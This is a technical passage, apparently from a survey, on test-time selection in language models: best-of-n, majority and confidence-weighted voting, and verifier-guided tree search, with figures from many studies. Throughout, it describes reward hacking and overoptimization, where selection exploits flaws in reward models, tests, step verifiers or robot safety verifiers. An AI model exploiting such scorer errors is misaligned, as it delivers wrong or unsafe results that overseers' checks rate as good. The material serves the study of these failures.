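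| Task | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder math | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K, the only task with answers in the predictor's training data. On the two harder tasks, using the reward model's score hurt more than it helped, and choosing the most familiar-looking answer without the score worked better. Combining the score with familiarity still left a drop of 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

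Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although the answer lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty is useful when good answers look like typical ones, but it would also count against a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

### Several scorers at once

Developers can also combine several reward models into an *ensemble*, which Aouad and colleagues list among the methods that can reduce overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers they cite, found that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

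The benefit of averaging depends on the kind of error, as the two example scorers show. Averaging four scorers with independent normal noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the true quality of the highest-scoring of 64 answers from 1.7 to 2.1. Averaging works badly against rare errors. If each of four scorers wrongly gives a 10 to a different one in every 1,000 answers, an answer with one such error still averages about 2.5, slightly more than the best of 64 ordinary answers. These answers are also four times as common as with a single scorer.

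Using the lowest of the four scores solves this problem, because a bad answer would need a high score from all four models to be selected. But if all four make the same error, neither the average nor the minimum helps. This is a realistic concern, since Gao and colleagues mention that reward models are correlated. Four models trained on the same comparisons may well all give high scores to long answers.

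### Test suites that pass wrong programs

A system can score code by running each program against tests, but tests check only some inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes. They used the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to accept programs, and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct.

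Suppose that, for some task, 1% of a model's programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests. The first program to pass then has a 50% chance of being correct, however many tries it takes. More tries only increase the chance that at least one program passes.

Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that pass the tests, a larger share are wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Even with unlimited retries, several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list passed even though it converted decimals to whole numbers, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

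Across many tasks, as a model makes more attempts, a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even without counting computation. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. At lower penalties, some models could make many more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains.

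These numbers come from older models and human-written tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer would remove it. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example. Any proof the checker accepts is valid, so more samples can only improve the chance of finding one. If the checker sometimes rejects valid proofs, the search only takes longer.

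Drawing more samples with such a verifier is safe for the goal it measures. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement captures what the mathematician meant or that the proof is easy to follow.

### Robot movements

Best-of-n selection is also used to control robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. All the experiments ran in simulation, so the researchers could add errors to the verifier while keeping the robot's environment accurate. They added about 10 centimeters of noise to the verifier's predicted object positions, or made its simulated arm respond too weakly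 or too strongly.

Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. Verifier errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations, but both measures still improved on average.

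Some tasks went much worse. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they show the effect strongly, and each figure for the soda task comes from only ten runs.

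Their count of unsafe choices is stronger evidence. For decisions with 75 saved candidates each, they applied a rule that considered only movements the verifier predicted to be safe. The rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it could choose among the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when it could choose among all 75. A safety filter that relies on the same predictions cannot catch these movements, because the verifier wrongly predicted that they were safe.

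Soft best-of-n helped with two of the three errors. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. No single setting was best on both measures for all three errors.

Khattar and colleagues also changed the weights of progress and safety in the score. In the tasks near human hands, this reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Across the 57 tasks not used to choose the new weights, however, the change made little difference when the simulated arm responded too strongly and worsened both safety and completion when the arm responded too weakly.

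## Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting under the name *self-consistency*. The prompt contains a few worked examples, so the model writes out its reasoning and then gives its answer after the words "The answer is". Software samples many chains for the same question, 40 in the main experiments, and extracts the final answer from each. It ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the chains agree on it.

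One test question used by Wang and colleagues asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model failed to subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains subtracted in different orders and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct chains tend to agree, while wrong ones make different mistakes and reach different answers. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% without any training, verifier or human labels. Five or ten chains usually gave most of the gain.

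A model may reach the same answer through thousands of different chains, and the probability of the answer is the sum of those chains' probabilities. Majority voting estimates which answer is most probable. Drawing more chains makes this estimate more reliable but does not change which answer the model is most likely to give. In the terms used for best-of-n, agreement with the model's other answers is the proxy reward and correctness is the true reward.

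Majority voting also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't suit essays, because two good essays on the same subject would count as different answers.

### A ceiling on selection pressure

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. The table shows how often each answer wins a vote among n independent chains if the software breaks ties at random.

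| Chains (n) | A wins | B wins | C wins | KL of the vote, in nats | Best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0.07 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 66% | 31% | 2% | 0.24 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0.78 | 5.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 12.8 |

Once A always wins, its probability has risen from 0.4 to 1, and the KL divergence from a single try is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats. In general, the divergence approaches log(1/p) as the number of chains grows, where p is the probability of the model's most common answer. A million chains of 8,000 tokens each would use 8 billion tokens and still produce only about 0.92 nats. The best-of-n formula gives more than that with six candidates.

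The result is the same if the system also shows the user a reasoning chain picked at random from those that gave the winning answer. If it shows the most persuasive of those chains instead, it adds a second round of selection, and the ceiling no longer applies to the whole output.

The ceiling is low when the model is fairly sure of its answer, only 0.1 nats at p = 0.9. Voting can select much more strongly on hard problems with many possible answers, when the model's answers are widely scattered. If the most common answer has a probability of 5% and each of the others at most 1%, the ceiling is 3 nats, and about 500 chains make that answer win almost every time. The winner's share of a large vote is an estimate of p, its probability in a single try.

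### When more votes lower accuracy

If A is the correct answer in the table, voting raises accuracy from 40% with one chain to 66% with 64 and 97% with 1,024. If B is correct, the same procedure, with the same tokens and the same KL divergence, eventually makes a wrong answer almost certain. Accuracy first rises slightly, from 35% with one chain to 36% with 16, because the vote eliminates C before it settles between A and B. It then falls to 31% with 64 chains and 3% with 1,024.

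Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proved that the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. They call a question easy if the correct answer is the model's most common one, and hard if some wrong answer is more common. More votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so accuracy on a test set with both kinds can rise and then fall as votes are added.

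Suppose, for example, that every question has two possible answers, and that the model is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single chain then gets 67% of the questions right on average. A vote among five chains gets 71%, the highest accuracy for any odd number of chains. With 101 chains, accuracy falls to 61%, lower than with a single chain, and it approaches 60% as more chains are added. Accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly because 85% is far from an even split, so a few votes bring it close to 100%. Accuracy on the harder questions falls more slowly because 40% is closer to an even split.

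Chen and colleagues tested majority voting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 500 questions about whether evidence supports a claim. Accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one hard question, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and one wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls always returned the wrong one.

This is overoptimization as defined earlier, even though no reward model is involved, because agreement keeps rising while correctness falls. The damage is limited, since at worst the system returns the model's most common answer to each question. An answer that the model writes once in a thousand tries has almost no chance of winning a large vote against one that it writes 40% of the time, whereas best-of-n can return it often if the scorer ranks it first. Voting filters out rare mistakes, but if most chains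 share a misconception from training, they outvote the rest, and the high agreement makes the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

### How many chains a vote can use

The number of chains a vote needs varies widely from problem to problem. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four small open models on seven sets of problems with up to 128 chains. For each problem, they found the smallest number of chains that gave the best accuracy and compared it with the number that worked best for the whole set. With majority voting, the average problem needed between 6% and 50% of the number that worked best for its set.

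Their breakdown for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, on the math problems of MATH-500 shows where the extra chains go:

| Effect of more votes | Share of problems | Average number of chains needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 63% | 1 |
| Always wrong | 4% | 1 |
| Accuracy falls | 3% | 1.3 |
| Accuracy rises | 29% | 52.1 |
| No clear trend | 2% | 14.2 |

On the problems in the top row, nearly every chain gives the same answer, so log(1/p) is close to zero and voting has almost no effect on which answer is chosen. The 29% of problems that keep improving determine how many chains the whole set gets. Voting looks less favorable with other combinations of model and problem set. When the older Qwen2.5-7B answered problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, going from 1 chain to 128 lowered accuracy on 31% of the problems, by an average of 10 percentage points,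 and raised it on 47%, by an average of 32 points.

Votes also settle early. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) interrupted each chain every 500 tokens and made the model answer with what it had so far. On average, the eventual winning answer first took the lead when the chains had reached 31% of the length of the longest one. Early leads were often unstable, so the paper's controller waits through a warm-up period and stops only once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row. It also drops chains that keep disagreeing with the leading answer. Across four Qwen3 models, this cut total tokens by 22% to 26%. Average accuracy changed by half a point or less for three of the models and fell by about two points for the fourth.

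In the same experiments, an ordinary vote among 64 chains used about a million tokens per problem, but the longest chain had only about 31,000, so a per-chain budget would count about a thirtieth of the computation. The total token count, however, can overstate the optimization, because a million tokens of voting may apply a few tenths of a nat of selection or none. Accuracy gains can be correspondingly small. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) report in *Fork-Think with Confidence* that a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model solved 58.7% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, another mathematics competition, with single chains and 62.6% with votes among 32 chains, which used over thirty times the tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gained more on the same problems, from 64.0% to 75.4%.

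### Weighting votes by confidence

Many newer systems give some chains more votes than others. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, ask the model after each chain whether its answer is correct and use the probability of a "yes" as the confidence c. The chain then gets a vote proportional to

exp(c/T)

where T is a setting that controls how much confidence counts. With a very large T, all votes are equal and the method is plain majority voting. As T approaches zero, the single most confident chain decides the result, which is best-of-n with the model's confidence as the scorer.

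Between those extremes, a large weighted vote converges on the answer with the highest product of probability and average weight. In the example with answers A, B and C, B wins if its chains have on average 1.2 times the weight of A's, because 0.35 × 1.2 is 0.42. The divergence then approaches log(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats, instead of 0.92. Weighting turns a vote into scorer-based selection when the weights differ by more than the vote counts do. Weights that hardly vary don't have this effect. Wang and colleagues weighted chains by their length-adjusted probability under the model and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains.

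The setting T limits how rare a winning answer can be. Since c lies between 0 and 1, no chain can have more than exp(1/T) times the weight of another. For an answer with a probability of 0.1% to beat one with 40%, its chains need an average weight 400 times as high, which is possible only if T is below about 0.17. Below that value, a rare answer can win if the model is confident enough in it, so weighted voting no longer protects against rare errors as plain voting does.

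Confidence is a fairly weak guide to which answer is right. Taubenfeld and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the same question and found that the right one had higher confidence in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, ten votes weighted by confidence matched the accuracy of about 19 unweighted votes on average across nine models. The best-calibrated confidence measure they tried helped least. A measure can be well calibrated by giving high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, but weighting can change the result of a vote only if confidence differs between answers to the same question.

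Filtering chains can select more strongly than weighting their votes. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 512 chains per problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and held a weighted vote among those. Keeping a tenth of the chains can increase an answer's share up to tenfold, so an answer given by 5% of all chains could end up with half of those left. They measured confidence from the model's token probabilities near the end of each chain. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 97.0% with plain voting to 99.9%, but on problems from HMMT, a harder student competition, it fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu, Wang and colleagues warn that relying on very few chains can produce wrong answers when the model is biased. A model that is confident in its wrong answers would produce this kind of drop.

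*VecCISC* (2026) weights votes using a separate critic model that reads representative chains for each answer. *ParaTempo* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops unpromising chains partway and starts new ones from the text of the most confident chain. Because these chains share a beginning, their votes are no longer independent, and a mistake in that beginning counts several times.

### Voting on every step of a long task

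The ceiling of log(1/p) applies to each vote, and an agent that votes on every action holds many votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a fresh model call for each move, showing the model only what it needs for that step. It keeps sampling until one proposed move is k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

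p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

Suppose the model picks the right move 99% of the time. Without voting, it would make its first mistake after about 100 moves and have almost no chance of finishing. If the system accepts a move only once it leads by three votes, the chance of a perfect solution is 34%. With a lead of four votes, the chance is 99%, and the system needs only about four short calls per move.

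Each of these votes selects very weakly, since log(1/0.99) is about 0.01 nats. Over a million moves, however, the divergences from an agent that samples each move once add up to more than 10,000 nats. Such an agent would essentially never produce the delivered sequence. Each chain is short and each vote is small, so neither would look unusual in a log. Voting on the final result could not produce this sequence, because none of the complete attempts would be correct.

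Meyerson and colleagues require that at every step no wrong move is more likely than the right one, which is a stricter condition than for a single question. If the right move has a probability of 40% at just one step and a single wrong move has the other 60%, voting until one move leads by four votes picks the right move only 16% of the time. A perfect solution then becomes unlikely however reliable the other steps are. The system also discards responses with signs of confusion, such as a wrong format, because these are likely to contain errors that several samples share.

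In tasks without a single right move, voting at each step can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant choice. Suppose an agent must choose between two suppliers a hundred times, and each sample has a 55% chance of picking the first. With one sample per decision, the agent uses both about equally. If it keeps sampling until one supplier is 20 votes ahead, it picks the first in about 98 of the 100 decisions. The total divergence from its choices without voting is about 51 nats, even though voting on any one decision can contribute at most 0.6. Testing the agent on one decision at a time, without voting, would reveal only a small bias.

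## Tree search guided by a verifier

When a system votes on every move of a long task, the weak selection from each vote adds up to strong selection. Selection also adds up in tree search, but within a single solution, because the search chooses among several versions of each step and still gives the user one chain of ordinary length.

The partial solutions form a tree. The problem is at the root, each branch adds a step, and each complete path ends in an answer. In experiments with math problems, a step is usually a paragraph, so software can split the text at blank lines.

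### Scoring unfinished solutions

Tree search needs a scorer that works on partial solutions, which have no final answer to check. Researchers call a model trained for this a *process reward model*, or step verifier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested two kinds. One predicts whether each step is correct, and the other estimates how likely the partial solution is to lead to the right answer. The two can disagree, since a true statement about a triangle may not help find its area.

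Labeling steps by hand takes a lot of work. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) also found that a verifier trained on a public set of human labels was easy to exploit. They suspected that this was because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, while their own system used Google's PaLM 2. They instead had their model complete each partial solution several times, and trained the verifier to predict the fraction of completions that were right. If 4 of 16 completions are right, the partial solution has a value of 0.25. That value depends on the model writing the completions, so a good opening that the model can't finish gets a low score.

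Step scores are less reliable early in a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well these scores correlate with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is a problem for tree search because it has to use the early scores to choose which partial solutions to extend, whereas best-of-n can use the later ones.

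### Three search methods

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at every step. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per kept solution, the version Snell and colleagues tested writes 16 first steps and keeps the four with the highest scores. It then continues each one four times, which makes 16 candidates again. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, then chooses among them. It never returns to a partial solution it has dropped.

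*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) has the language model judge its own partial solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers, here 4, 9, 10 and 13, to make 24. The model proposes three steps at a time and rates the results "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 is 24. Adding 10 and 13 leaves 4, 9 and 23, which cannot make 24, so a good evaluator drops that branch. The system can explore the tree level by level, or follow one branch to its end and back up if it fails.

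*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used, drops nothing along the way. It repeats four operations:

1. Starting from the root, follow the most promising branches to a partial solution at the edge of the tree.
2. Add new steps there.
3. Let the model write on from a new step to a final answer.
4. Score that answer and update the average score of every step on the path.

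A common rule for choosing a branch in the first operation is to take the one with the highest value of

average score + c √(log V / v)

where V is the number of visits to the parent, v is the number of visits to the branch, and c controls how strongly the search favors unfamiliar branches. Suppose that c is 1 and one branch averages 0.6 after 20 visits, while another averages 0.5 after two. Their values are 0.99 and 1.74, so the search tries the second branch next.

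| Method | What the system extends | What it scores | What it discards during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | The best few partial solutions | Every new step | All other partial solutions, permanently |
| Tree of Thoughts | Partial solutions that look promising | Partial solutions, rated by the model itself | Those that look hopeless |
| MCTS | Branches with high averages or few visits | Final answers from trial runs | Nothing |

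Whichever method the system uses, the user normally sees only one path through the tree.

### How selection adds up over the steps

Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length. At each step, the system samples eight continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. It generates as many tokens as eight full chains but returns only one chain.

Each step is a best-of-8 choice, which has a KL divergence of at most log 8 − 7/8, or 1.2 nats. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences of its steps, each measured given the steps before it. The total is therefore

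KL ≤ 10 × (log 8 − 7/8) ≈ 12.0 nats

Plain best-of-8 generates the same number of tokens but is limited to 1.2 nats. Reaching 12 nats with best-of-n would take about 460,000 complete chains. Beirami and colleagues prove the general version of this bound, in which the number of steps can vary, and describe the procedure as a simple form of tree search.

Keeping more than one partial solution weakens the selection. The table compares searches that all generate eight candidates at each of ten steps. The last column gives the largest factor by which each search can multiply the probability of any particular chain.

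| Partial solutions kept | Continuations of each | Largest increase in a chain's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 4 | 2 | 4,096 times |
| 2 | 4 | 2.1 million times |
| 1 | 8 | 1.1 billion times |

These limits come from multiplying the number of chances each step has to be sampled, because the search can return a chain only if it samples every step. The first step has eight chances, and each later step has as many as there are continuations of a kept partial solution. When the search keeps two partial solutions, each has four continuations, so the limit is 8 × 4⁹. In the top row, the search drops nothing until the end, so it is ordinary best-of-8.

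Such large factors matter when a good solution needs many things to go right. Suppose a solution works only if all ten steps are right, and each step is right 40% of the time, regardless of the earlier steps. A single try then succeeds about once in 9,500 attempts. Plain best-of-8 succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, even with a perfect scorer. Choosing among eight continuations at each step, with a perfect step verifier, succeeds 84% of the time.

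The 12 nats are an upper limit, and several conditions affect how close a real system comes to it:

- The continuations must be fresh samples from the original model, not revisions of its rejected steps.
- The candidates must rarely tie, but some steps are nearly forced, such as solving x + 3 = 7. In the example with right and wrong steps, ties reduce the total from 12.0 to 8.2 nats.
- The selection favors a high step score, which may not lead to a good final answer. If a verifier gives higher scores to confident wording, the search applies that preference ten times.

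The number of steps matters as much as the number of candidates. If the system cuts the same solution into twenty half-length steps, the limit doubles to 24 nats. The longest chain, the total tokens and the number of candidates per step stay the same, so neither a per-chain budget nor a cap on total tokens would reflect the change.

Real systems can select more than ten times per answer. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS to train a model, builds solutions of up to 16,384 tokens in steps of 256 tokens, or about 64 steps. Choosing the best of eight candidates at each of 64 steps would have a limit of 77 nats. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports limits for systems that choose after every 16 tokens: 2.9 nats with two candidates, 9.4 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with sixteen. These limits correspond to about 15 choices per answer. Best-of-n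 would need about three trillion samples to reach 27.7 nats.

In practice, the saving seems to be useful but much smaller than the ratio of 460,000 to 8 suggests. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced this kind of block-by-block selection, using a scorer trained on partial text. According to Beirami and colleagues, this method generally achieves a similar tradeoff between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates as best-of-n.

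### What Snell and colleagues found in 2024

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did much better with small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse than best-of-n.

The results also depended on how hard the problems were. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 tries, then tested budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems.

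Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues took these as signs that the search was exploiting errors in the step verifier, a form of overoptimization. On easy problems the model already finds good solutions, so stronger selection can improve little and mostly amplifies the verifier's errors.

Snell and colleagues also tried *lookahead search*, which generates up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. They suggest that it exploited the verifier more strongly. The extra steps also counted towards the budget, so a search that looked three steps ahead could consider only a quarter as many candidates. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

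Choosing the search method by problem difficulty gave about the same accuracy with 16 solutions as best-of-n with 64. However, Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem and did not count those samples in the compute budget. A deployed system would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

### Where search failed to beat plain sampling

Later studies found the same weakness with other models. Cinquin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model and its step verifier on 23 sets of math problems.

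| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 72.7% | 82 |
| Best of 6 at every step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Best of 20 at every step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, four kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, though both generated far more tokens. MCTS generated nearly 130 tokens for every token in the solutions it returned, which totaled about 7 million tokens. Its average slightly understates its accuracy elsewhere, because it did very badly on one set of science questions. Without that set, it would be level with best-of-8.

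Increasing the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 raised the limit on KL divergence from about 9 to 18 nats but did not improve accuracy. For 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight plain solutions was correct, so the model often found correct solutions that the verifier failed to rank first. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a final answer only about half the time.

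Yu, Li and Wang studied what happens when the search drops every partial solution that could still succeed. They counted a problem as solved if any final solution was right, so the results did not depend on choosing among finished solutions. When each method produced one final solution, search guided by a verifier that checks steps scored over 20 percentage points higher than plain sampling on GSM8K. With 32 final solutions, it scored about 5 points lower on GSM8K and nearly 30 points lower on MATH. The search also used far more tokens, because it wrote eight candidates per step for each solution it kept.

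To find the cause, they completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion was right. When the verifier was the kind that estimates the chance of success, 77% to 89% of failed searches had generated a partial solution that could still succeed and then dropped it. Plain sampling drops nothing before the end, so an early scoring error can't remove a good solution.

Whether search helps at all can depend on the quality of the scorer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One was a trained step verifier, and the other was *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a text is to the model and needs no extra training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single sample to a search that keeps four of 16 candidates at each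 step.

| Model | Perplexity | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 0 | +3.4 |

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by random noise. If one candidate is right, its true quality is Δ higher than that of the others, and the scorer's noise has a standard deviation of σ, they put the largest useful number of candidates at

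1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

When Δ is 2.33 times σ, this is about 16. The formula estimates roughly when the best wrong candidate will outscore the right one. This does not mean that search is then worse than a single sample, because a candidate picked at random would be right even less often. The losses with perplexity probably have a more systematic cause, such as high scores for fluent steps that contain errors.

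*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) addresses scoring errors by keeping partial solutions that score well but also differ from each other. Similar solutions may share a scoring error, so a varied set is less likely to contain only overrated ones. The method improved on ordinary step-verifier search by 17% to 35% on average. In 14 of 16 settings, it beat every alternative tested, including those that score only complete solutions.

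In theory, search should have its greatest advantage on long solutions. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of samples its version of beam search needs grows only polynomially with length, while the guarantees for best-of-n can require exponentially many. The ten-step example shows why, since the chance of getting every step right in one try shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

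Their proof requires the right path to be more probable per token, on average, than any wrong one at every length. They construct a case where this condition fails and a search that keeps one path drops the right one at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. Their search ranks partial solutions by the model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. Like majority voting, it can't recover a correct approach to which the model assigns low probability.

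DeepSeek gave up on both step verifiers and MCTS while developing its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training against a step verifier leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the verifier takes additional resources. MCTS was difficult because text offers far more possible moves than chess and because the search depends on a value model that is hard to train.

### Gains from search in 2025 and 2026

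Search can still make a small model much more accurate when the steps are easy to check. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a step verifier was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three sets of math problems.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS to generate millions of solutions to 747,000 problems and trained both a model and its step verifier on the results, over four rounds. The model wrote each step in words and as Python code, which the system ran to check the step. Accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 41.4% to 86.4% for Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 mini. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, the system also solved 53.3% of AIME problems.

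These gains come from training and search together, so they don't show how much comes from search when the model answers a question. As with *BOND*, KL divergence measured from the trained model would miss the selection that training had already built into it.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes *AB-MCTS*, a form of MCTS developed by Sakana AI in which each node is a complete answer instead of a step. At every node, the system either generates a new answer or refines an existing one using feedback, such as the results of running a program on tests. It predicts the likely score of each option from the scores so far and chooses by sampling from these predictions. Ordinary MCTS fixes the number of branches at each node in advance, so it can't draw many more answers from the same prompt.

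AB-MCTS consistently outperformed both repeated sampling and ordinary MCTS at the same budget, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on programming and machine learning tasks. The per-step KL formula does not apply to AB-MCTS, because the model receives an earlier answer and its feedback before writing the next one. The score that guides the search may also differ from the final score. In programming contests, for example, public tests may guide the search, while hidden tests determine whether the program is correct.

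### What an agent needs before it can search

A system that solves math problems can return to an earlier step by deleting text. Deleting text does not undo the actions of an agent that edits files or buys things, so such an agent needs some way to try an action without committing to it.

If the agent works in a simulator or a sandbox, software can save and restore the state. Best-of-n only needs copies of the starting state, but tree search has to branch from points in the middle of a run, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out. Its system saves and restores a sandbox's files and running programs in milliseconds. SWE-Search applies tree search to software repair, using MCTS, and solves more problems than an agent that makes a single attempt.

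In other environments, only some actions can be undone. *AgentRewind* (2026) lists systems that reach a previous state by replaying earlier actions or by returning to an earlier page in a browser. *AgentRewind* itself restores both the environment and the agent's context, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. None of these methods can undo an email sent in a branch that the search later discards.

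An agent can also search over predicted outcomes. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), another survey, describes RAP, a method that combines MCTS with a *world model*, which predicts what would happen after each action. The agent doesn't have to try the actions for real, but prediction errors act like scoring errors. A search over many plans may pick one that succeeds only in the world model, as sometimes happened with the robot verifier.

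*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose which branch to continue. The model saves its progress at intervals, along with a short summary. It then reads all the summaries, chooses a saved state and writes an instruction for continuing from it. Software restores that state, including the files in programming tasks. No verifier scores the states, and the segments run one at a time.

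On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent, a system that runs parts of a task in separate branches. On a set of research questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% correctly with TreeFlex, 42.8% with FoldAgent and 41.5% when it kept its whole history in one context. Li and colleagues trained the model separately for each system, so the differences do not measure the effect of search alone.

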